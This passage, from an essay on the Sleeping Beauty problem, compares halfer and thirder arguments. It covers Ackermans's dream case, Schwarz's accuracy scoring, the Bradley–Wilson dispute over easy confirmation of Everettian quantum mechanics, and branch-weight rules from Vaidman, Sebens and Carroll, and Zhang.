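| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The argument against 1/2 does not require four equal credences. Let x be her dreaming credence in "Heads and Monday". If her dreaming credence in Heads is 1/2 and she thinks it might be Tuesday, x is less than 1/2. Waking changes her credence in Heads to x/(x + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. These halfers have little reason to object to a dreaming credence of 1/2 in Heads, because they hold that only relevant new evidence should change a credence, and the dream contains none.

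In 2003, Bradley objected to an earlier argument of this kind by Cian Dorr. In Dorr's version, Beauty wakes on Tuesday even after Heads, and her memory of Monday soon returns, so she can discover that she is in "Heads and Tuesday". In the original problem, as in Ackermans's version, she sleeps through Tuesday after Heads, so she can never discover this.

A halfer might still deny that Beauty can conditionalize on waking when she could never have observed the alternative. To keep her credence in Heads at 1/2, Beauty would then have to transfer all her credence in "Heads and Tuesday" to "Heads and Monday". Ackermans applies this transfer rule, which some double halfers accept, to a case in which you know that it is June but have no idea of the date. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands Heads, you die after five seconds unless today is June 1. If you survive, the rule implies that you should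 be 50 percent confident both that the coin landed Heads and that today is June 1, whereas ordinary conditionalization gives a probability of 1/31.

The halfer can also reply that the original Beauty has no dreams. But if Beauty's credence should depend only on her evidence, a dream that carries no information about the coin should make no difference to it. Even a Beauty who slept dreamlessly could work out what she would have believed in the dream. Ackermans concludes that only those who think rational belief depends on more than a person's current evidence can give this reply.

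The argument also fails if the researchers erase her memory only after Tails. If Beauty dreamed on Tuesday after Heads, she would then remember Monday, so if she had no memory of Monday while dreaming, she could already rule out "Heads and Tuesday". Ackermans acknowledges this exception, which covers the version Schwarz uses.

### Choosing the most accurate credences

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 but concedes that Beauty's evidence on waking supports Heads only to degree 1/3. In the earlier post he had called himself "a halfer about degrees of belief, but a thirder about objective support". He thinks a person should not always proportion her beliefs to her present evidence, and he defends this view separately in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025). Her earlier beliefs matter too, and because Beauty may lose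 her memory of Monday, she cannot be sure of updating them in the ideal way. The best she can do is plan, on Sunday, to wake with the credences she expects to be most accurate.

An accuracy score measures how close a set of credences comes to the truth. If the coin lands Tails, Beauty will hold the same credences twice, on Monday and on Tuesday. Schwarz averages the two scores, which gives each Tails awakening a weight of 1/4 and the Heads awakening a weight of 1/2. With the kind of score he uses, the best credences equal these weights, so she should wake with credence 1/2 in Heads. If she learns that it is Monday, the remaining weights are 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, and her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. Adding the two Tails scores instead would give all three awakenings the same weight, and the best credence in Heads on waking would be 1/3.

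Schwarz argues for averaging scores using the example of a traveller called Fred. While Fred sleeps, a machine destroys his body and recreates it on one moon if a coin lands Heads, or on two moons if it lands Tails. If scores are added, Fred should wake two-thirds confident of Tails, and anyone who takes EQM seriously should become steadily more confident of it as the branches multiply, without any relevant evidence. Schwarz finds both results implausible. He also argues that if all scores are positive, adding them makes it better to split into many people with inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones. Wilson agrees about EQM but denies that Beauty's days work like branches, so the example of EQM gives him no reason to average her scores.

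Ackermans objects that averaging makes Beauty's answer depend on details that should not matter. If the researchers also erase her memory after Heads, her plan from Sunday determines what she believes on Wednesday too. Wednesday then gets some of the weight in the average, even though she never confuses it with Monday or Tuesday.

| When the researchers erase her memory | Credence in Heads on waking |
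|---|---|
| On Monday night, only after Tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 |
| On Monday night, whatever the result (David Lewis) | 1/3 |
| After every awakening (Elga) | 3/7 |

In a more extreme case, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days after Tails and erase her memory each time, but tell her the date at once on every day except Monday and Tuesday. Her situation on those two days is much the same as before. But averaging spreads the weight of Tails over a million awakenings, so she should be about 99.9998 percent sure of Heads when she wakes on Monday.

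Schwarz discusses another problem about Wednesday, which Kenny Easwaran raised. Suppose Beauty goes to sleep for the second time with credence 1/2 in Heads and Monday, 1/4 in Tails and Monday, and 1/4 in Tails and Tuesday. If it is Monday and the coin landed Tails, the memory reset will override whatever she plans to believe next. If she drops that possibility, her credence in Heads on Wednesday seems to become 2/3, although the intuitive answer is 1/2. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz replies that we should not treat her as literally splitting in two, since she was certain to wake on Wednesday in any case. He thinks 1/2 is probably right, but is not sure how to derive it on every theory of rational choice.

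To repair the accuracy defence, Ackermans proposes averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. Beauty should then answer 1/2 in all three versions in the table and in the case with a million awakenings. The revised rule also lets halfers who care only about accuracy reply to the dream argument by accepting that dreaming changes Beauty's answer. If the researchers erase her memory whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, the rule gives 1/4 to each of the four dreaming situations, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3 when she wakes from a dream. If she has not dreamed, it should be 1/2. (Ackermans's preprint in one place gives 1/2 for her credence on waking from a dream, but four equal credences give 1/3.)

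But the revised rule gives conflicting credences if the researchers will tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. After they tell her, she can distinguish her Monday beliefs from her Tuesday beliefs, so the rule no longer averages the two. From Sunday's point of view, Monday comes once whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so her most accurate credence once she hears that it is Monday is 1/2. But if she wakes with 1/2 and then conditionalizes, she will hold 2/3. Ackermans weights her accuracy before and after she hears the day equally and finds, using a standard measure called the Brier score, that she should wake with a credence of about 0.42. Schwarz's original rule avoids this conflict because it gives 2/3 on Monday from either point of view, but it makes her answer depend on what the researchers do to her memory after Heads.

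## Can a thirder avoid easy evidence for many worlds?

According to thirders, Beauty's credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as soon as she wakes, before she sees any coloured paper. Bradley's challenge is that Wombat's credences should then shift too, after the measurement but before he looks at the result. There is one location of observation if ST is true and two if EQM is true, so his credence in EQM should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Seeing Up or Down would leave it at 2/3, because each result had a probability of 1/2 on both theories. Attention to selection procedures therefore cannot help the thirder, because it prevents a rise when Wombat sees the result, and this rise happens before then.

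Each two-way branching would double the odds, so ten of them would raise Wombat's credence in EQM above 0.999. Since branching happens all the time, Bradley concludes that thirders must accept that EQM is easily confirmed unless they can say how the two cases differ. In his reply to Wilson, he admits that he had barely argued for this conditional, which seemed to follow from the parallels.

Some people accept shifts of this kind. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, an observer should reason as if she were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers. Nick Bostrom, who formulated the assumption, rejects it. *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty* (Widstam 2020) retells his counterexample. Physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one with a trillion times as many observers as the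 other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

Bradley lists Bartha and Hitchcock, Dieks and Peter Lewis as defenders of similar positions. They use the extra support for large populations to cancel the Doomsday Argument, according to which our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. Bradley doubts there is any comparable shift against EQM to cancel.

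### Wilson's appeal to chance

Wilson replies that a chance process settles how the coin lands, but not whether EQM or ST is true. When Beauty wakes, she loses her evidence that the toss is effectively chancy, because it might be Tuesday. Wombat loses no comparable evidence, because whichever theory is true was already true before the measurement, and he can still use all the evidence he had about which one it is.

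Wombat does lose track of where he is, since he knew he was on the original branch and now might be on either of two. Wilson considers this loss irrelevant and supports his view with a different picture of EQM, which he and Simon Saunders defend. On the usual picture, the Up and Down branches share a past. On the "diverging" picture, they are separate worlds from the start and match exactly until the measurement. Wombat already lives in one of them and does not know which result it will contain, so the measurement cannot make him lose track of where he is. Wilson thinks the choice between the two pictures should not affect how past results bear on EQM.

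This is a good objection to any shift in credence that depends on losing track of where one is, but it does not remove a shift that comes from counting observers. If the worlds were separate from the start, EQM already implied two Wombats before the measurement, so someone who favours theories with more observers would have favoured EQM then.

Wilson invents a theory called God's Gambling Game to show what a true counterpart of Sleeping Beauty would look like. Whenever someone measures a spin, God tosses a fair coin to choose Up or Down and creates a branch with that result. He then tosses a second coin. If it lands Heads, he stops, and if it lands Tails, he creates another branch with the other result. An observer who is certain of this theory and has not yet seen her result might be on the first branch after Heads, the first branch after Tails, or the second branch after Tails. If she reasons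 as a thirder, she should give each possibility a probability of 1/3, and so be two-thirds confident that there are two branches.

Wilson accepts this result but says it is harmless. It changes her credences about what happened if the theory is true, without making the theory itself more probable. Similarly, he says, if Beauty suspected the researchers of lying about their procedure, waking up would not show that their coin was fair.

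Wilson also considers a Sleeping Beauty case without chance. On Sunday, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in Fermat's Last Theorem. The researchers will wake her only on Monday if the theorem is true, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it is false. Wilson sets aside the requirement that an ideal reasoner know every mathematical truth and asks how Beauty's credence should change.

Two of the main arguments for 1/3 now fail. Repeating the experiment would not produce a mixture of awakenings, because the theorem is either true every time or false every time. The Principal Principle doesn't help either, since a mathematical statement has a chance of 0 or 1. Wilson concludes that nothing prevents Beauty from keeping her credence of 1/2 when she wakes, and that the resemblance to Wombat's situation gives her some reason to keep it. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalizing takes her credence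 in the theorem to 2/3. (Wilson's paper gives 1/3 here, which is her credence that the theorem is false.)

### An odd number of stars

Bradley answers that chance only sets Beauty's starting credence. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether waking gives her evidence that changes this credence, and the reason she started at 1/2 should not affect whether it does.

This description of Elga's argument is not quite right. Elga applies the Principal Principle again after Beauty wakes, to fix her credence in Heads on the supposition that it is Monday. Bradley rejects that step, but here he has granted it for the sake of argument, so he cannot say that chance matters only on Sunday. He needs to show that something other than chance could fix Beauty's credence in Heads given that it is Monday.

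Bradley's next example comes close to showing this. Beauty has a credence of 1/2 that the number of stars visible on Monday night will be even. If it is odd, the researchers will wake her on Monday only, and if it is even, on both Monday and Tuesday. He assumes that the number of stars is not a matter of chance, and invites anyone who disagrees to choose another fact. The example avoids both complications of the Fermat case, because an ideal reasoner need not know how many stars will be visible, and the number can vary when the researchers repeat the experiment.

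If Wilson's distinction is right, Beauty should be a halfer here. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence that an odd number of stars will come out that night rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did for the theorem. The day of the week would then be evidence about the number of stars. Wilson called the corresponding result for a coin "crazy", and this one seems no better.

Wilson suggests, but never explicitly says, that Beauty should be a halfer in cases without chance, so he could give up that view. But the problem also affects his remark about the researchers' coin. Suppose Beauty begins with a credence of 1/2 that the coin is fair and 1/2 that it has two heads. If waking doesn't change these credences, as Wilson says, and she is a thirder on the supposition that the coin is fair, she gives credence 1/6 to each of the three awakenings possible with a fair coin. Learning that it is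 Monday then gives her evidence that the coin has two heads, raising her credence in that to (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5.

The stars example is therefore a successful objection to the claim that thirders need chance. Treating the day as irrelevant to the stars seems just as reasonable as treating it as irrelevant to a future toss, and a thirder who does so gets 1/3 in both cases.

### What if God tossed a coin to choose the theory?

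Bradley also adds chance to the quantum case. In "Indecisive God", God cannot decide between a world where ST is true and one where EQM is true, so he tosses a fair coin. This makes the truth of EQM a matter of chance, and Bradley says Wilson must then accept easy confirmation. But it would be very strange if our evidence for EQM depended on whether God tossed a coin or knew all along what he wanted.

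Bradley regards Indecisive God as a version of God's Gambling Game with one toss for the whole world instead of one for each measurement, and he calls that difference insignificant. But the two cases also differ in their branches. In the Gambling Game, the first branch, which corresponds to Monday, exists however the second coin lands, while the second branch, which corresponds to Tuesday, exists only after Tails. Indecisive God has no extra branch of this kind. Whether an observer sees Up or Down, she might be in a world of either type.

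So Wombat has nothing like Beauty's worry that it might be Tuesday, because no position he might occupy would prove that EQM is true. By Wilson's definition, God's toss remains effectively chancy for him and his credence should stay at 1/2, whether or not God tossed a coin. Objecting that simply being an observer after a measurement is inadmissible evidence for EQM would assume what Bradley has to show.

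This difference also lets a thirder accept the verdict about the stars without accepting easy confirmation. Elga's argument requires one location, such as Monday, that leaves the hypotheses at their initial probabilities, and another, such as Tuesday, that rules one of them out. Up and Down do not fill these roles because each is compatible with both theories. Coloured paper makes the two cases look more alike, but a Beauty who sees red might still be awake on a Tuesday.

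Indecisive God is more troubling for a thirder whose reason for answering 1/3 is that a third of all awakenings follow Heads. If God created many worlds in this way and someone in each made one measurement, two-thirds of the observers afterwards would be in worlds where EQM is true. This kind of thirder should accept the shift towards EQM, unless she has a reason not to count an observer on a branch as a whole observer.

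### Days, branches and successors

Papineau and Durà-Vilà argued that Everettians assign credences below 1 to future results because reality will branch, whereas a Beauty who is certain to wake on both days stays on a single branch. They concluded that on Sunday she should be certain that she will wake on Monday and that she will wake on Tuesday. Peter Lewis replied that the two cases are the same from the subject's point of view. In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà answered that rational credences follow objective probabilities, which depend on whether there really are separate branches.

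Wilson thinks they confuse the probability that someone wakes on Monday with the probability that it is Monday now. The first is 1 for Beauty, but the probability that someone sees Up is also 1 if EQM is true. After the measurement, Wombat does not know which branch he is on, just as Beauty does not know which day it is. Their distinction may still answer Peter Lewis's argument, which concerned credences before the measurement, but it does not explain why Wombat's credence in EQM should stay the same after it.

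Peterson (2009), in *Qeauty and the Books*, argues for 1/3 for Beauty and the Everettian's usual credences in the quantum case, using series of bets at different times that would guarantee a loss. He suggests that the halfer would be right if two successors each woke once, instead of one person waking twice. Wilson objects that Peterson does not explain why this difference should affect Beauty's credence in Heads. Cases can also vary smoothly between one continuing person and two distinct ones, so the right credence would have to jump from 1/3 to 1/2 somewhere in between, perhaps without anyone being able to tell where. Bradley finds Wilson's criticisms of both proposals reasonable.

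### Adding up branch weights

Lev Vaidman, a physicist who defends EQM, offers a reason not to count each branch as a whole. He calls a branch's weight its "measure of existence". In *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, he applies this measure to a Beauty whose researchers use a quantum coin. Heads and Tails both occur, each on a branch of weight 1/2. The two Tails awakenings happen one after the other on the same branch, so each has that branch's full weight. The three awakenings therefore have equal weight, and Beauty's credence in each should be 1/3. Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013) defend this answer against Peter Lewis in *The measure of existence of a quantum world*.

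The table compares the cases, including Peter Lewis's version with a second quantum coin.

| Case | Weight of each location | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wombat, if ST is true | 1 | 1 |
| Wombat, if EQM is true | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Beauty on the Heads branch | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beauty on the Tails branch, Monday and Tuesday | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Two coins: Beauty after Tails, on Monday or Tuesday | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 |

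Erasing Beauty's memory gives her another awakening without dividing the branch's weight, as a measurement would. Peter Lewis's second coin turns one Tails branch of weight 1/2 into two branches of weight 1/4 each, which is why he got the halfer's answer. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), Vaidman calls this an error that becomes clear when the measure of existence is considered.

Vaidman says in *All is Psi* (2016) that he postulates the rule that credence should follow weight. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll try to derive it from the principle that a person's credences about a detector should not depend on changes elsewhere that don't affect her or the detector.

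Suppose Alice has measured a spin with equal amplitudes for Up and Down and has not looked at the result. A second display shows a heart if the result is Up and a diamond if it is Down. Reversing the display's wiring should not change her credence in Down. It also should not change her credence that the display shows a heart, if she considers only the display. But a heart means Up under the original wiring and Down under the reversed wiring, so her credences in Up and Down must be equal. The method extends to unequal weights by dividing the larger branch into parts of equal weight.

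For Beauty, this reasoning makes Heads on Monday and Tails on Monday equally likely. A stronger form of the principle, under which where or when her duplicates exist also doesn't matter, makes Monday and Tuesday equally likely after Tails, so each awakening gets probability 1/3. In the case with two quantum coins, the same principles give Heads probability 1/2.

### Does the rule compare theories?

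Wombat's question is whether EQM is true, but these arguments mostly concern what to believe if it is. Vaidman assumes many worlds throughout his quantum argument. He extends the answer to a classical coin by saying that Beauty should treat it like a quantum coin.

Sebens and Carroll divide each observer's weight by the total for all observers in one universe who cannot tell their situations apart. This gives the probability of being a particular observer if that universe exists, but not the probability that it exists. To test theories, they carry credences from before the measurement over to the period after branching. In one example, Alice gives equal credence to two states of a particle, one with a weight of 0.9 for Up and the other with 0.1. Seeing Up raises her credence in the first state to 0.9. They do not argue that branching itself should leave her credences in the two states unchanged,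 which is what Bradley asks thirders to justify.

A thirder could extend the rule by comparing the totals in the table across theories. Wombat's total is 1 whether ST or EQM is true, so his credence in EQM stays at 1/2 after the measurement. A thousand more branchings would not change this, since the weights would still add up to 1. Beauty's total is twice as large for Tails as for Heads, so she gets 1/3. This would give thirders the explanation Bradley asked for, without relying on chance.

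The extended rule removes easy evidence for branching, but it would still provide easy evidence for theories with more observers on each branch. If one theory implies a trillion times as many people in the same situation as another does, its total is a trillion times larger, and the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion follows again.

Widstam avoids easy evidence for many worlds by using weights only for possibilities that all exist on branches, and reasoning as a halfer about which theory is true. On this view, Wilson was right to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, but the difference comes from branching rather than chance. The drawback is that Beauty must be a halfer about the number of stars, and Widstam accepts that what day it is should then affect her credence about that number.

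The thesis makes clear that Widstam's defence also assumes that EQM is true, which is awkward for someone still deciding whether to believe it. Suppose Beauty gives EQM and ST a credence of 1/2 each and knows that the coin is quantum. If she keeps those credences on waking, and follows Widstam in giving Heads 1/3 if EQM is true but gives it 1/2 if ST is true, her overall credence in Heads is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. Her credence in Heads then depends on her credence in EQM.

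### Zhang's charge of double normalisation

Zhang rejects the weight argument even for someone who is certain of EQM. He reports that Groisman and colleagues write one quantum state for Monday, in which Beauty is awake on both branches, and another for Tuesday, in which she is awake after Tails and asleep after Heads. Each of the four combinations of outcome and day has amplitude 1/√2 and so weight 1/2. When Beauty wakes, she rules out "Heads and Tuesday" and divides her credence equally among the other three.

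Normalising a set of numbers means rescaling them so that they add up to 1. Zhang objects that Groisman and colleagues should not have rescaled the weights, because the weights were already normalised in the states they wrote down. He says a weight is the probability of a world, not of an event within it. Since the coin splits the world once and the Heads world has a weight of 1/2, he concludes that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2.

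Every conditionalization rescales the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, so rescaling is not in itself a mistake. Zhang also rescales to get the halfer's credence of 2/3 in Heads on Monday. But he is right that the four weights are not yet a set of probabilities for Beauty's possible situations. They add up to 2, because each branch appears once for Monday and once for Tuesday.

Turning branch weights into credences requires a further assumption. If each awakening gets the full weight of its branch, the three weights are equal and Heads gets 1/3. If awakenings on the same branch split its weight, the Tails awakenings get 1/4 each and Heads gets 1/2. The Born rule assigns 1/2 to the Tails branch either way and does not settle how to treat the two awakenings on it. Zhang's objection shows that 1/3 does not follow from quantum mechanics alone, but to get his own answer he has to assume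 that the awakenings split the weight. Wombat's case doesn't depend on this choice, because each branch of his measurement contains one observer and the weights add up to 1 without rescaling.
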